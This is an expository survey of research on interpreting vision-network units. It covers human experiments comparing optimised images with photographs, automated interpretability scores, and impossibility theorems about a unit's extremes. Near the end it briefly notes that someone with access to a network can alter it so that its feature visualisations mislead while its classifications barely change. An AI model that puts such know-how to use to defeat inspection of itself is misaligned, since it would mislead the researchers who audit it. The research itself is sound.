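The researchers measured each activation before the step that replaces negative totals with zero, so a photograph can drive a channel far below zero. These negative references may share a pattern of their own. One early channel, for example, seemed to contrast horizontal stripes with vertical ones.

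In the first experiment, ten people who knew about convolutional networks judged 45 channels of GoogLeNet under three conditions: with nine positive and nine negative optimised images, with the same numbers of photographs, and with no references. The researchers picked 36 channels at random and the other nine because their optimised images looked easy to interpret. The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, and used 80 randomly chosen channels. It also varied the number of references and whether they included negative ones. The margins in the table are two standard errors.

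| References shown | Optimised images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: nine positive, nine negative | 82% ± 4 | 92% ± 2 |
| Second experiment: nine positive, nine negative | 72% ± 4 | 91% ± 3 |
| Second experiment: one positive | 64% ± 5 | 73% ± 4 |

The paper's abstract gives 65% for a single optimised image. People who saw no references scored close to 50%, so they couldn't work out the answer from the queries alone. With photographs as references, people were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner.

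Optimised images clearly helped, but by different amounts in the two experiments. The calculation used earlier for the covered photographs, now with guessing at 50%, gives the share of trials in which people got the answer from the references. For optimised images, it was 64% in the first experiment and 44% in the second, although the presentation was the same. For photographs, it was 84% and 82%. Borowski and colleagues don't explain the drop. The second experiment had different participants and channels, and each person did fewer trials of each kind, so any of these could be responsible. The often-quoted 82% for optimised images is the accuracy before correcting for guessing in the first experiment, the better of the two results.

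Experts did no better than laypeople in the second experiment (p = .44), although a comparison of 10 people with 13 could easily miss a small advantage. Neither kind of reference worked significantly better for hand-picked channels, and pooling both kinds showed only a small advantage for those channels. These results suggest that the units shown in published optimised images are fairly typical in how well people can predict them, although critics had suspected researchers of choosing unusually clear ones.

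The more helpful kind of image varied by channel. For one channel in a fairly high layer, four of the ten participants chose correctly with optimised images and nine with photographs. For another, in the highest layer tested, nine chose correctly with optimised images and four with photographs. Ten answers per channel is a small sample, but the second case suggests that optimised images can occasionally explain a unit better than its top photographs. Borowski and colleagues thought both cases were hard because the reference images were so varied.

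Participants also rated, from −100 to +100, how intuitively the optimised images explained photographs that activate the same channel. They did this for three channels whose images looked easy to interpret. Ratings varied widely and averaged near zero. After the second experiment, they had risen significantly for only one channel. Some participants called the images exhausting, and four said that their first gut feeling was more reliable than careful thought. People could therefore use these images to predict activations without feeling that they understood the images.

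### Whether photographs have an unfair advantage

The queries were photographs, so photographic references had an advantage. Suppose a channel responds to fur, and most of its top photographs show dogs on lawns. A participant who thinks the channel responds to lawns will often choose correctly, because the correct query probably shows a dog on a lawn too. An optimised image that contains only fur doesn't provide the lawn as a clue, even if it represents the channel more accurately.

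Borowski and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that people explain a unit mainly to understand how it behaves on natural inputs, so a test should use them. They added that supporters of optimised images had considered it a strength that the images don't have to look like photographs, because this was supposed to show more precisely what a unit responds to. If so, the images should have helped people predict responses to photographs, but they helped less than photographs did.

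The reply justifies the choice of queries, but it doesn't show that people who saw photographs had understood the channel. Matching lawns predicts activations well as long as fur and lawns occur together, but it fails when a square covers the dog and leaves the lawn visible. The occlusion task described earlier made changes of this kind, and people scored 67% with either kind of reference. That is consistent with some of the photographs' advantage coming from things that accompany the cause, but the occlusion task was also harder in other ways, which might have hidden a real difference. A cleaner test would keep the two-choice task but use queries that separate the likely causes, such as a fur coat indoors and an empty lawn.

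The optimised images also nearly always activated their channels about ten times as much as the photographs did. To make the comparison fairer, Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimisation once the activation matched that of the photographs. The resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful, so this wasn't practical.

### Nine networks and less extreme queries

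GoogLeNet might have been a special case, because researchers had tuned their methods to it. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the same task online with nine networks. The smallest, GoogLeNet, had 6.8 million weights, and the largest had 89 million. Some had learned from about a million ImageNet photographs, others from 400 million captioned pictures. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of these responses passed the quality checks. In the main comparison, 30 people judged each unit.

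The researchers had to adjust the optimisation settings, because those that suited GoogLeNet failed on other networks, and the best values could differ even between two units in the same layer. Their program therefore ran each search for at least 2,500 steps and until progress slowed. For each unit, it then chose the strongest diversity term that still gave images at least as activating as any photograph. Weak activation therefore can't explain the optimised images' poor results in this study.

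Photographs were still more helpful in all seven networks for which the researchers made optimised images (the other two were vision transformers). People scored around 80% with photographs, whichever network they were judging, and no network was easier to predict than GoogLeNet. With optimised images, people tended to score lower on the most accurate classifiers, but there was no such trend for photographs.

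One of the networks was a ResNet-50 trained to resist the tiny changes that make ordinary networks misclassify an image. Its optimised images helped people significantly more than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, and more than those of every other network except GoogLeNet. A likely reason is that the fine patterns of fooling images are less common in networks trained this way. Even for this network, photographs helped far more than optimised images.

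When participants saw optimised images, their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had predicted the unit's response correctly. Their confident answers were more often correct than their hesitant ones for at most two networks, compared with almost all the networks when they saw photographs.

Photographs and optimised images also tended to help people predict the responses of different units. In a few networks, units that people predicted well from photographs were moderately likely to be predicted well from optimised images too, but this did not hold generally. How well people can predict a unit's response therefore depends on the images they study as well as on the unit.

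Zimmermann and colleagues then made the queries less extreme for two networks, the ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on captioned pictures. In the original version, the correct query came from roughly the top 200 of ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs. In the medium version, it came from the 99th percentile, so about 13,000 photographs activated the unit more. They moved the wrong query inwards from the other end in the same way and kept the references the same. People who saw photographs as references did much worse than before, and those who saw optimised images fell close to chance. The researchers tested only photographs on harder versions, and performance kept falling as the correct query moved to the 95th and 85th percentiles.

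The researchers describe the step to the 99th percentile as making the task only slightly harder. The query is still in the top 1%, but it ranks about 60 times further down than before. The result still matters for explaining ordinary behaviour, because 99% of photographs activate the unit less than this query does. The original scores of about 80% apply to the very ends of the activation range. They also don't identify the units people understand more broadly, since units that scored high in the easy version often scored lower in the harder ones.

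The harder versions could be unfair if a unit responds to one thing at its extremes and another at moderate levels. Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether the activations formed separate clusters and found a single peak that tapered smoothly. This makes a sharp switch less likely but doesn't rule out a gradual one. If dogs produce activations from 4 to 10 and cars from 1 to 6, the combined distribution can still look smooth. Whether or not the task is fair, people who saw only the extremes could say little about the rest of the unit's range. Geirhos and colleagues also analyse this limit mathematically.

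### Answering by elimination

Participants can also find the correct query without learning what activates the unit. If the negative references all show corn and one query shows corn, the other query must be the answer. A few participants in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues said they had used this strategy, so the second experiment included versions without negative references.

Colin and colleagues measured how well elimination works by repeating the task with photographs for two of the nine networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They kept the negative references but replaced the positive ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000. These photographs give almost no information about what activates the unit, so people who relied on the positive references should have scored 50%. Participants scored significantly above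 chance for both networks, with 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 people, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (46 people, 1,840 trials).

In the 2023 experiment, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, which makes ResNet-50 look slightly easier to understand. When Colin and colleagues subtract the scores people achieved without useful positive references, ViT-B/32 scores higher.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
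|---|---|---|
| Score with all references | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative positive references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23 points | 26 points |
| Difference as a share of the room above the second score | 57.5% | 56.9% |

(The paper gives 27 points for the transformer, probably because the difference was calculated before rounding.) A higher baseline leaves less room for improvement, and the last row adjusts for this, as the calculation for the covered photographs did. The result is 0.23/0.40, or 57.5%, for ResNet-50 and 0.264/0.464, or 56.9%, for ViT-B/32, so the two networks are practically tied by this measure.

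The reversal by subtraction is also uncertain, because the transformer's resulting lead is 3.4 points, plus or minus 3.7. That margin combines the sampling errors of the four scores, which are each between 1.5 and 2.3 points if we treat the trials as independent. The original 3-point gap was not strong evidence either, because Zimmermann and colleagues found few significant differences between networks. The control shows that raw scores can't support a ranking this close, but it doesn't establish the opposite ranking.

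*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI systems, similarly defines an explanation's usefulness as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. If people without the explanation see no references at all, their accuracy is probably close to 50% for both networks, and ResNet-50 keeps its lead. If they see references with only the information about what activates the unit removed, the lead disappears.

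It is debatable whether elimination counts as understanding. People who notice that corn lowers a channel's activation have learned something true about the channel. But the researchers read GoogLeNet's activations before negative totals became zero, and the next layer receives zero whether a total is −5 or −50. A participant could therefore do well by learning what distinguishes the most negative positions from mildly negative ones, a difference that has no effect on the rest of the network.

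The control also matters when comparing photographs with optimised images, because elimination may have helped people more when they saw photographs. Their negative references were then photographs too, and a wrong query could closely resemble them. With optimised images, the negative references were computed to lower the activation and are probably harder to match with a photograph. Colin and colleagues tested elimination only with photographs, so the size of this effect is unknown.

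Elimination can't explain the whole gap, because photographs also did better in both versions of the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues that left out the negative references and so gave people nothing to eliminate. With one positive reference and nothing else, people scored 73% with a photograph and 64% with an optimised image, a difference of 9 points with a margin of error of about 6. With nine positive and nine negative references, the gap was 19 points. Some of the increase may come from elimination and some from seeing nine examples instead of one. The 2023 experiment always included negative references, so elimination may have inflated its gaps too.

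The language model that Gu and colleagues used to predict activations may also have relied partly on elimination. Photographs that barely activate a feature may have helped it interpret the photographs that activate it most, but the model could also have rejected whichever query looked more like the low-activation examples. It had less scope to do this because the two queries in each pair were similar overall.

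Colin and colleagues avoided the problem by asking people to point to where a feature responds or to describe it, instead of choosing between two photographs. People therefore couldn't answer by eliminating the wrong photograph.

### Replacing the human judge with a similarity score

Human judgements are too expensive to collect for whole networks. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Several groups have therefore tried to compute what people would choose.

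A program that stands in for human participants needs to be checked against them. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) compared automated measures of explanation quality with human performance and concluded that the automated measures did not represent what matters to people. Those measures concerned explanations of a network's final decisions, while the two-choice task for hidden units is easier to imitate because a program can choose the query that looks more like the references.

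Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues built a program of this kind in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023). It used LPIPS, which measures how different two images look by comparing the activity they produce inside AlexNet. For each query, the program found the most similar of the nine positive references, then chose the query with the closer match. The researchers compared its choices with people's on units of ResNet-50. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement, the program reached 0.71 in the early layers and did worse in the later ones.

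Klindt and colleagues also computed a simpler index that involves no queries, the average similarity among a unit's five most activating photographs. A unit scores highly if its top photographs look alike, so the index measures something closer to recognisability than to predictability. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) presents related measures of how clear a unit's example images are and whether they share one theme. In studies with more than 218 people, these measures correlated with human judgements at above .74. They could be very useful for finding units that are easy to describe, but a unit could have nine matching top photographs and still respond strongly to something else.

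The most thoroughly tested substitute for the two-choice task came in 2024, when Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, introduced the Machine Interpretability Score. It uses DreamSim, a measure of similarity that its developers had adjusted to match human judgements. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a query q and a set of references E. For each query, the program computes

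D(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

where E⁺ is the set of positive references and E⁻ the set of negative ones. D is high if the query looks more like the positive references. The program then turns the difference between the correct query, q⁺, and the wrong one, q⁻, into a probability of choosing correctly:

p = σ((D(q⁺) − D(q⁻)) / 0.16), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of queries. The researchers set the constant 0.16 using human results for 5% of the units. The paper's formula multiplies by this constant instead of dividing by it, but the program can't be multiplying. DreamSim similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the difference can't exceed 4. Multiplying it by 0.16 would limit p to about .65, but the paper reports scores of .99.

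Suppose the correct query has a similarity of 0.60 to the positive references and 0.30 to the negative ones, while the wrong query has 0.35 and 0.45. Then D is 0.30 for the correct query and −0.10 for the wrong one. The difference is 0.40, and p is σ(2.5), or about 0.92.

Across 767 units, the score has a correlation of .80 with the share of people who chose correctly. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that noise in the human scores limits this correlation to about .82, because each one comes from only about 30 answers. If a unit's true human score is 80%, the score measured from 30 answers will typically be off by about 7 points.

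The correlation was .98 for average scores per network, but that is a less demanding test. It covers 14 points, because two networks appear in several settings, and a wide spread of scores makes a high correlation easier to get. When LPIPS replaced DreamSim, the correlation was equally high for the averages but only about .5 for individual units. A similarity measure can therefore rank networks well but do poorly at identifying which units people can predict.

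The researchers also tested the score on units that nobody had judged before. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they selected the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then gave the two-choice task to 236 people. The high-scoring units had an average score of .99, while the low-scoring ones averaged .63 in GoogLeNet and .59 in ResNet-50. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring ones, and in between on randomly chosen units. This is good evidence that the score identifies easy and hard units in advance. With the same settings, the score also worked at the level of networks when the references were optimised images, with a correlation of .95.

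If a measure of resemblance can predict so much of the variation between units, then people probably succeed at this task largely by matching images, which they can do without a theory of what the unit responds to. This makes the objection about photographic references more serious, since two photographs usually resemble each other more than either resembles an optimised image. The correlation doesn't prove that people match images in every trial, because it concerns average scores for units, not individual choices.

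Elimination is also built into the score. We can rearrange the difference as

D(q⁺) − D(q⁻) = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁺)] + [s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻)]

The first bracket measures how much better the correct query matches the positive references. The second measures how much better the wrong query matches the negative ones, which is the information used in elimination. In the example above, the first is 0.25 and the second 0.15. If the positive references were uninformative and the first bracket fell to zero, p would still be σ(0.15/0.16), or about .72. The program by Klindt and colleagues avoids this because it uses only positive references. Calculating the 2024 score from the first bracket alone would be an easy way to check whether elimination affects the ranking of networks.

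Zimmermann and colleagues applied their score to more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human judges. GoogLeNet ranked first, but the network averages ranged only from about .80 to .91. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −.54). Much of the difference between networks came from a minority of units that scored little better than chance.

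Klindt and colleagues had found directions in a layer's activity whose top photographs looked more alike than those of single neurons. But in an exploratory test with the 2024 score, directions from two kinds of sparse autoencoder were not systematically easier to predict than the original units.

Zimmermann and colleagues also followed a ResNet-50 through 100 passes over the training photographs. Its average score was above chance even before training, when its weights were random. Judging by the example images, these untrained units seemed to depend heavily on colour, so someone could predict a unit's response by choosing the bluer photograph. The score rose to about .93 after the first pass, then declined while the network's accuracy kept improving. The researchers suggest that early training produces detectors for simple colours and shapes, which later training replaces with more complex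 detectors that people find harder to recognise.

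## What a unit's strongest images leave unknown

When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced photographs that produced extreme activations with ones that produced merely strong activations, people who had studied optimised images did little better than chance. They may have misread the images, or the images may not have contained the information they needed. An optimised image shows what pushes a unit's activation towards its maximum, but many different units could reach their maximum with the same image.

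Erhan and colleagues, who proposed such images in 2009, hoped that a unit's best image "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". Geirhos and colleagues examined this hope by working out how much one can infer about the rest of a function from its highest and lowest points, and by comparing how a network processes optimised images and photographs. Their paper appeared in 2023, and they published a revised version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024.

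### Predicting a unit from its extremes

Suppose an image x is a list of colour values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and f(x) is a unit's activation, scaled the same way. Suppose we also know the images with the lowest and highest activations, x_min and x_max, and their activations, f_min and f_max. Geirhos and colleagues write these four facts as Φ(f). We usually learn less from real optimised images, because gradient ascent may stop well short of the true maximum.

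We want a rule that takes Φ(f) and predicts the activation for any new image. The paper calls such a rule a decoder, and it could be a formula, a program or a person's judgement. The laziest decoder ignores the new image and always answers (f_min + f_max)/2, halfway between the extremes. Its error is never more than half the range. The main theorem says that, for neural networks in general, no decoder comes with a better guarantee than this. For every decoder D and every unit f, there is a possible unit f′ that has the same extremes in the same places, so that Φ(f′) = Φ(f), and for which

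max over x of |f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2

where D(x) is the decoder's prediction for image x.

The proof needs only two simple functions. Imagine an image with a single pixel, whose brightness x runs from 0 to 1, and two units:

f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

f₂(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x)

Both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. But f₁ stays at 0 until x reaches 0.5 and only then climbs, while f₂ climbs straight away and has already reached 1 at x = 0.5. At that brightness, one unit outputs 0 and the other outputs 1. The decoder receives the same four facts about both, so it makes the same prediction for both and must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. (Because of the flat stretches, f₁ also has its minimum at other brightnesses, and f₂ its maximum. Tilting those stretches very slightly removes the ties and barely changes the error.)

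Networks can easily compute such functions. A standard neuron with a weight of 2 and a constant of −1 computes f₁, and f₂ takes one neuron and a subtraction. The same pair also shows that we can't reliably tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum, which is roughly what people had to judge in the two-choice task.

Knowing more about the unit often doesn't help. If we know that its output never falls as x rises, both f₁ and f₂ remain possible, because neither ever falls. Both also remain possible if we know that training found the best possible fit to its data, because each is the best solution to some training problem. Knowing that the function is convex, meaning that it never rises above a straight line between two of its points, rules out f₂, but other pairs of convex functions still force an error of at least a quarter of the range.

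A strict enough limit on how steeply the activation can change would exclude both f₁ and f₂, which cross their whole range while x changes by half its scale. Networks trained to resist tiny changes to an image come closer to meeting such a limit, which fits the earlier finding that optimised images helped people more for a ResNet-50 trained this way than for an ordinary one. These networks are still very far from the guarantee. The one of these that Geirhos and colleagues examined, a ResNet-50, had learned to resist changes of up to 4 levels out of 255 in each colour value, which is 1.6% of the scale, compared with the 50% over which f₁ and f₂ cross their range.

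### Two linear units with the same best image

Even units that only add up their inputs can share both extremes. Suppose that a measures how much fur an image shows and b how clearly it shows a pointed ear, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and consider two units:

f = 0.9a + 0.1b

g = 0.1a + 0.9b

Units f and g both have a minimum of 0 at (a, b) = (0, 0) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 1), where a is the amount of fur and b the amount of pointed ears. The strongest image for either unit shows a furry animal with pointed ears. For fur without ears, at (1, 0), f outputs 0.9 and g outputs 0.1. Someone who knew only the strongest images and the two extremes would have to make the same guess for both units. A guess of 0.5 is off by 0.4 for each, and any other guess is further off for one of them.

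Geirhos and colleagues prove the two-input case with a different pair of units, which have their minimum at (0, 1) and their maximum at (1, 0). They also state in their proof that the extremes fully determine a linear unit whose minimum is at (0, 0). This is wrong, and f and g are counterexamples, because the extremes fix the sum of the two weights but not how it divides between fur and ears. The theorem still holds, and correcting the mistake slightly strengthens the case against relying on extremes. With only one input, the two extremes do determine the whole line, because there is only one weight.

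A penalty on the image can separate the two units. Suppose we maximise the activation minus ½(a² + b²). For f, increasing a raises the activation at a rate of 0.9 and the penalty at a rate of a, so the search stops at a = 0.9 and, likewise, at b = 0.1. The best image for f is therefore (0.9, 0.1) and the best image for g is (0.1, 0.9), which are the units' weights. The paper mentions this possibility in a remark. An image prior can thus add information about a unit as well as obscure it, if we know exactly which penalty produced the image. The observer would still have to notice that one image shows a lot of fur and only a hint of an ear. The method also recovers the whole function only because these units are linear.

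Showing people more of a unit's top images doesn't solve the general problem, because two units can share their five or ten best images and still respond very differently to others. Geirhos and colleagues therefore say the argument also applies to top natural images. The tilted distributions described earlier include photographs with moderate scores, so they provide some of the missing information about how a unit responds to other images.

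### Worst cases and real units

These theorems concern guarantees, and a method can work without one. People guided only by optimised images still chose the right photograph more often than chance, at least when the photographs were extreme. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, because a person's way of reading the images may happen to suit the units in the experiment. But for every unit it suits, there is another possible unit with the same extremes for which it gives wrong answers. As far as Geirhos and colleagues know, the person cannot tell in advance which kind of unit they are looking at.

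How much this matters depends on how often misleading units occur in trained networks, since the theorem shows only that they are possible. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions of a sort that training could easily produce. They acknowledge that they don't know how often it does, and that finding out would require a detailed understanding of which networks training tends to produce, which is itself a large open problem. The experiments with people partly answer the question. If misleading units were as common as helpful ones, people would have averaged about 50% across many randomly chosen units, but they scored well above that. This result is reassuring only about photographs at the ends of a unit's range.

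A decoder can be wrong about more than isolated inputs, although the theorem counts only its single worst error. Between their two extremes, f₁ and f₂ differ by half the range on average. A large enough network can also be built to give any activations within its range to a chosen set of photographs while keeping the same extremes. The mathematics therefore doesn't guarantee that a decoder will be right about photographs and wrong only about unimportant inputs, such as a patch of static.

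Geirhos and colleagues then looked for signs that simpler units are easier to understand. If a unit is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere, so gradient ascent moves the image in a straight line. The more the gradient turns from one step to the next, the less linear the unit is along that path. The researchers used 84 GoogLeNet units for which Zimmermann and colleagues had measured how well people predicted activations. For each unit, they started from the 20 photographs that activate it most, ran 512 steps of gradient ascent from each, and measured the angle between successive gradients. People tended to score higher on units with smaller angles (rank correlation −.36, p = .001).

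That correlation comes from the first couple of steps, and it weakened when the researchers included all 512 steps. They also measured how far each path strayed from the straight line between the starting photograph and the finished image, and found no relation to people's scores (.02, p = .86). A correlation of −.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the units' ranks. It is also the best result from several path lengths and two measures, so it probably overstates the relation. The researchers call it preliminary evidence and suggest that a better test would be to train networks to be more linear and see whether people then understand their units better.

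### Measuring units on random photographs

The impossibility results apply when we see only a unit's extremes. We can avoid these limits by recording the unit's activations on a random sample of photographs, which also covers its ordinary behaviour. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived guarantees for explanations based on such samples.

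Yan and colleagues describe a concept such as "cat" as a function c(x), the probability that image x shows a cat. A program compares each concept in a fixed list with the unit's activations across all the images in the sample, scores the match using a measure such as accuracy, precision or IoU, and picks the concept with the best score. Yan and colleagues observe that this is roughly the reverse of training, which searches for a network that matches human labels. They could therefore adapt existing mathematical bounds on how much worse a trained network can do on new data than on its training data.

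The result is simplest for accuracy, the share of images for which the unit and the concept agree, with the unit counted as active or inactive. Let n be the number of random images and k the number of concepts on the list. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every concept's score in the sample is within

r = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

of its score over all the images that the sample represents. The chosen concept's true score can then be at most 2r below that of the best concept on the list. With 1,000 concepts and δ = 0.05, r is about .07 for 1,000 photographs and .01 for 50,000. This holds whatever function the unit computes, whereas someone who sees only the extremes needs strong assumptions about the function.

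A poor description can still have a reliable score. In one of the simulations by Yan and colleagues, the concept appears in 1 image in 1,000. The unit responds to 5% of all images, including 90% of those that show the concept. The accuracy is 95.1%, but the precision, which is the share of activating images that show the concept, is below 2%. This resembles the butterfly neuron that Gale and colleagues described. Precision reveals the problem but takes more data to measure, because only the images that activate the unit count towards n. If 5% of 50,000 photographs activate it, r rises from .01 to about .05.

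Yan and colleagues also repeat the search on resampled sets of photographs to see whether the answer changes. They use the results to construct a set of possible concepts with a known probability of including the right one. Neither procedure guarantees anything about images unlike those in the sample. Random samples also tend to miss rare responses. If a unit responds strongly to something that appears in 1 photograph in 100,000, a sample of 50,000 will probably contain no example of it, but a search for the unit's strongest images might find it.

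### Different routes to the same activation

A unit's activation depends on all the layers before it, and two images can produce the same activation through different channels in those layers. For example, a photograph of a cat might raise a network's cat score through channels that respond to ears and whiskers. An optimised image might raise the score just as much through channels that respond to fine textures, while barely activating the ear channels. Geirhos and colleagues argue that optimised images can explain how a network processes photographs only if the network processes both in similar ways.

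They tested this with the output units of an ordinary GoogLeNet, because each of these units stands for a known category. They chose ten categories at random and made ten optimised images for each, using the method from *Feature Visualization*. They compared these with photographs from ImageNet's validation set, leaving out any that the network misclassified.

To compare two images, they took all the activations in a layer and calculated Spearman's correlation, which ranks each image's activations from lowest to highest and measures how well the two rankings agree. A value of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. They did this for 138 layers and parts of layers. Comparing two images in the largest, which has 802,816 values, takes about a third of a second. They estimated that a full comparison across all 1,000 categories would have taken about 1,800 years.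 Even for ten categories, they sampled only some of the possible pairs.

A raw correlation is hard to interpret, because activity in a layer is somewhat alike for any two images. The researchers therefore put each layer's result on a scale set by the photographs:

similarity = (s_opt − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_same is the average correlation between photographs of the same category, s_diff is the average between photographs of different categories, and s_opt is the average between a category's photographs and its optimised images. A similarity of 1 means the optimised images match a category's photographs as well as those photographs match each other. A similarity of 0 means they match no better than photographs of different categories, such as cats and airplanes, match each other. If a layer has an s_same of .30, an s_diff of .20 and an s_opt of .21, the similarity is (.21 − .20)/(.30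 − .20), or .1.

The similarity was about zero through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, an optimised image of a cat and a photograph of a cat produced activity no more alike than photographs of a cat and a pizza did. The similarity increased in the last third, as we would expect, because the optimisation makes the image excite the category's output unit, which gets its input from the layers just before it. Two other measures of correlation gave the same result.

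Optimised images look very unlike photographs, so Geirhos and colleagues tested whether other unusual images would do as badly. They recalculated s_same and s_diff with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same categories as ImageNet, but standard networks are about 10–15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only things outside ImageNet's categories. In both collections, photographs of the same category still produced much more similar activity than optimised images and ImageNet photographs did, except in the last few layers. The researchers concluded that an ordinary degree of unfamiliarity can't explain the result.

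This control isn't entirely convincing, because both photographs in a pair came from the same collection and so were unfamiliar in the same way, whereas the main test compared an unusual image with an ordinary one. A closer control would compare photographs of cats with drawings of cats, which, like the unusual images, show the category without looking like photographs.

### What the route comparison supports

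Geirhos and colleagues tested ten output units of one network, using one method of making images. The optimised images produced activity unlike that produced by photographs through most of the network. This result is narrower than their conclusion that optimised images do "not explain how neural networks process natural images".

The experiments with people mostly concerned hidden channels, which the comparison didn't cover. A channel in an early layer has only a few layers before it, whereas an output unit has the whole network, so the routes to an early channel have fewer ways to differ. The paper suggests that different routes may explain why photographs helped people more than optimised images did, but nobody has shown that the routes differ for the channels those people judged. Researchers could test this by using each channel's top natural images in place of photographs of a category.

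The measure may also penalise optimised images for leaving out things that don't matter to the unit. It compares the activity of an entire layer, position by position, and photographs of a category have more in common than the object itself. If most photographs of a dog breed show one animal in the middle of a lawn, some of their similarity comes from the lawn and the layout. An optimised image that showed only what excites the unit would lack both and score lower, even though supporters of the method consider this selectivity its main advantage. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that an image could also pass and still mislead. If a unit responds to grass and its optimised image shows realistic cows on grass, the activity will look natural, but the viewer will wrongly think the unit responds to cows. Top natural images pass automatically because they are photographs, and the method Görgün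 and colleagues developed would have an advantage because it imitates the activity of photographs.

*Feature Accentuation* also found that conventional optimised images take a different route from photographs. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) presents a method that starts from a photograph, x₀, and maximises

φ(x) − λ·‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where φ(x) is the unit's activation, h(x) is the activity in a chosen layer, and λ determines how closely that activity must stay to the original photograph's. With λ at zero, the images drifted towards conventional optimised images. With a high λ, they hardly changed. At moderate values, images made for an output unit followed the typical route for its category even more closely than real photographs did, on average.

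Some of this similarity is built in, since the method starts from a photograph and penalises departures from the network activity that photograph produces. Still, it suggests that researchers can increase a unit's activation without making the network process the image in an unnatural way. The altered images can mislead in other ways. When the researchers used the method to raise the school-bus score of a photograph of an iguana, it added features of a school bus. The original photograph had strongly suppressed that score, but an observer might conclude from the altered image that the network had found something bus-like in the original.

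### Outgoing connections and silent units

How the network uses a unit's activation depends on the unit's outgoing connections, the weights by which neurons in later layers multiply its output. The calculation of φ(x) stops at the unit and doesn't include these weights, so an optimised image carries no information about them.

Three units with identical incoming weights could all respond to smoothly curving tubes. They would have the same top photographs and, if the search started from the same noise, the same optimised images. But their outgoing weights to a neuron that raises the teapot score could be +2, −2 and 0. An activation of 5 in each unit would then change that neuron's total by +10, −10 and 0, so the first unit would be evidence for a teapot, the second would be evidence against it, and the third would have no effect. To tell them apart, we have to examine the outgoing weights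 or change the units' outputs and see what happens, as in the ablation experiments. Geirhos and colleagues quote a similar warning from Leavitt and Morcos that optimised images can encourage people to assume that a neuron's behaviour represents that of the whole network.

A unit can also have no effect on the network's response to photographs, whatever its outgoing weights are. Geirhos and colleagues call a unit silent if it never activates for any photograph in the training set. A channel is silent only if it outputs zero at every position in every one of those photographs.

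Researchers can optimise an image for a silent unit because it still has incoming weights. Suppose the weighted total of its inputs lies between −9 and −1 for all 1.3 million training photographs. The unit outputs zero every time, but some patterns bring the total closer to zero than others. If researchers run gradient ascent on the total, before negative values become zero, the search can follow these differences until the total reaches, say, +30. The image may contain textures or shapes as clear as those in any other unit's image. Further training on the same photographs is unlikely to make the unit useful, because a slight change to its incoming weights leaves its output at zero and so doesn't affect the classification error.

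If a unit outputs zero for every ImageNet training photograph, removing it would not change how the network classifies any of them. Someone who saw only the unit's optimised image might name the unit and assume that it helps the network recognise something. Checking its activations on the training photographs would reveal the mistake. A unit that is silent on ImageNet might still respond to other kinds of picture, such as drawings or X-rays, so "silent" describes its behaviour on a particular collection.

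Active units may have a milder form of the same problem. An optimised image can activate a channel far more strongly than photographs do, so it shows what drives the channel to a level that photographs may never produce. Later layers may respond differently at that level.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimised images mislead while its classifications hardly change. They recommend using optimised images to form ideas about what a unit does, testing those ideas in other ways, and always looking at photographs as well.

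## What an unrecognisable image shows

Gale and colleagues found that few people saw an object in the optimised images of a typical hidden unit in AlexNet. When people see nothing in a unit's image, there are at least four possible explanations:

- The search found a pattern that excites the unit but means nothing to people.
- The unit is polysemantic, and its image mixes several unrelated things or shows fragments of them.
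- The unit responds to one real feature of photographs that has no everyday name, such as the border between a sharp area and a blurred one.
- The network has discarded differences that people can see, so an image that looks like static to us produces the same activity as a photograph of a dog.

We can't tell these possibilities apart by looking at the image, and more than one may be true of the same unit. To separate them, we need other evidence, such as the unit's top photographs or the activity of a whole layer.

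### Patterns that excite the network but mean nothing to people

The best-known examples are the fooling images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). People can't recognise these images, but AlexNet assigns them to categories with over 99% confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had hoped that the images would be recognisable.

"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" generates its images by three methods, two of which imitate evolution. In those two, a program stores the best image so far for each of the 1,000 categories. It repeatedly picks one of these images, alters it at random and runs it through the network. The new image replaces the stored one in every category where it scores higher.

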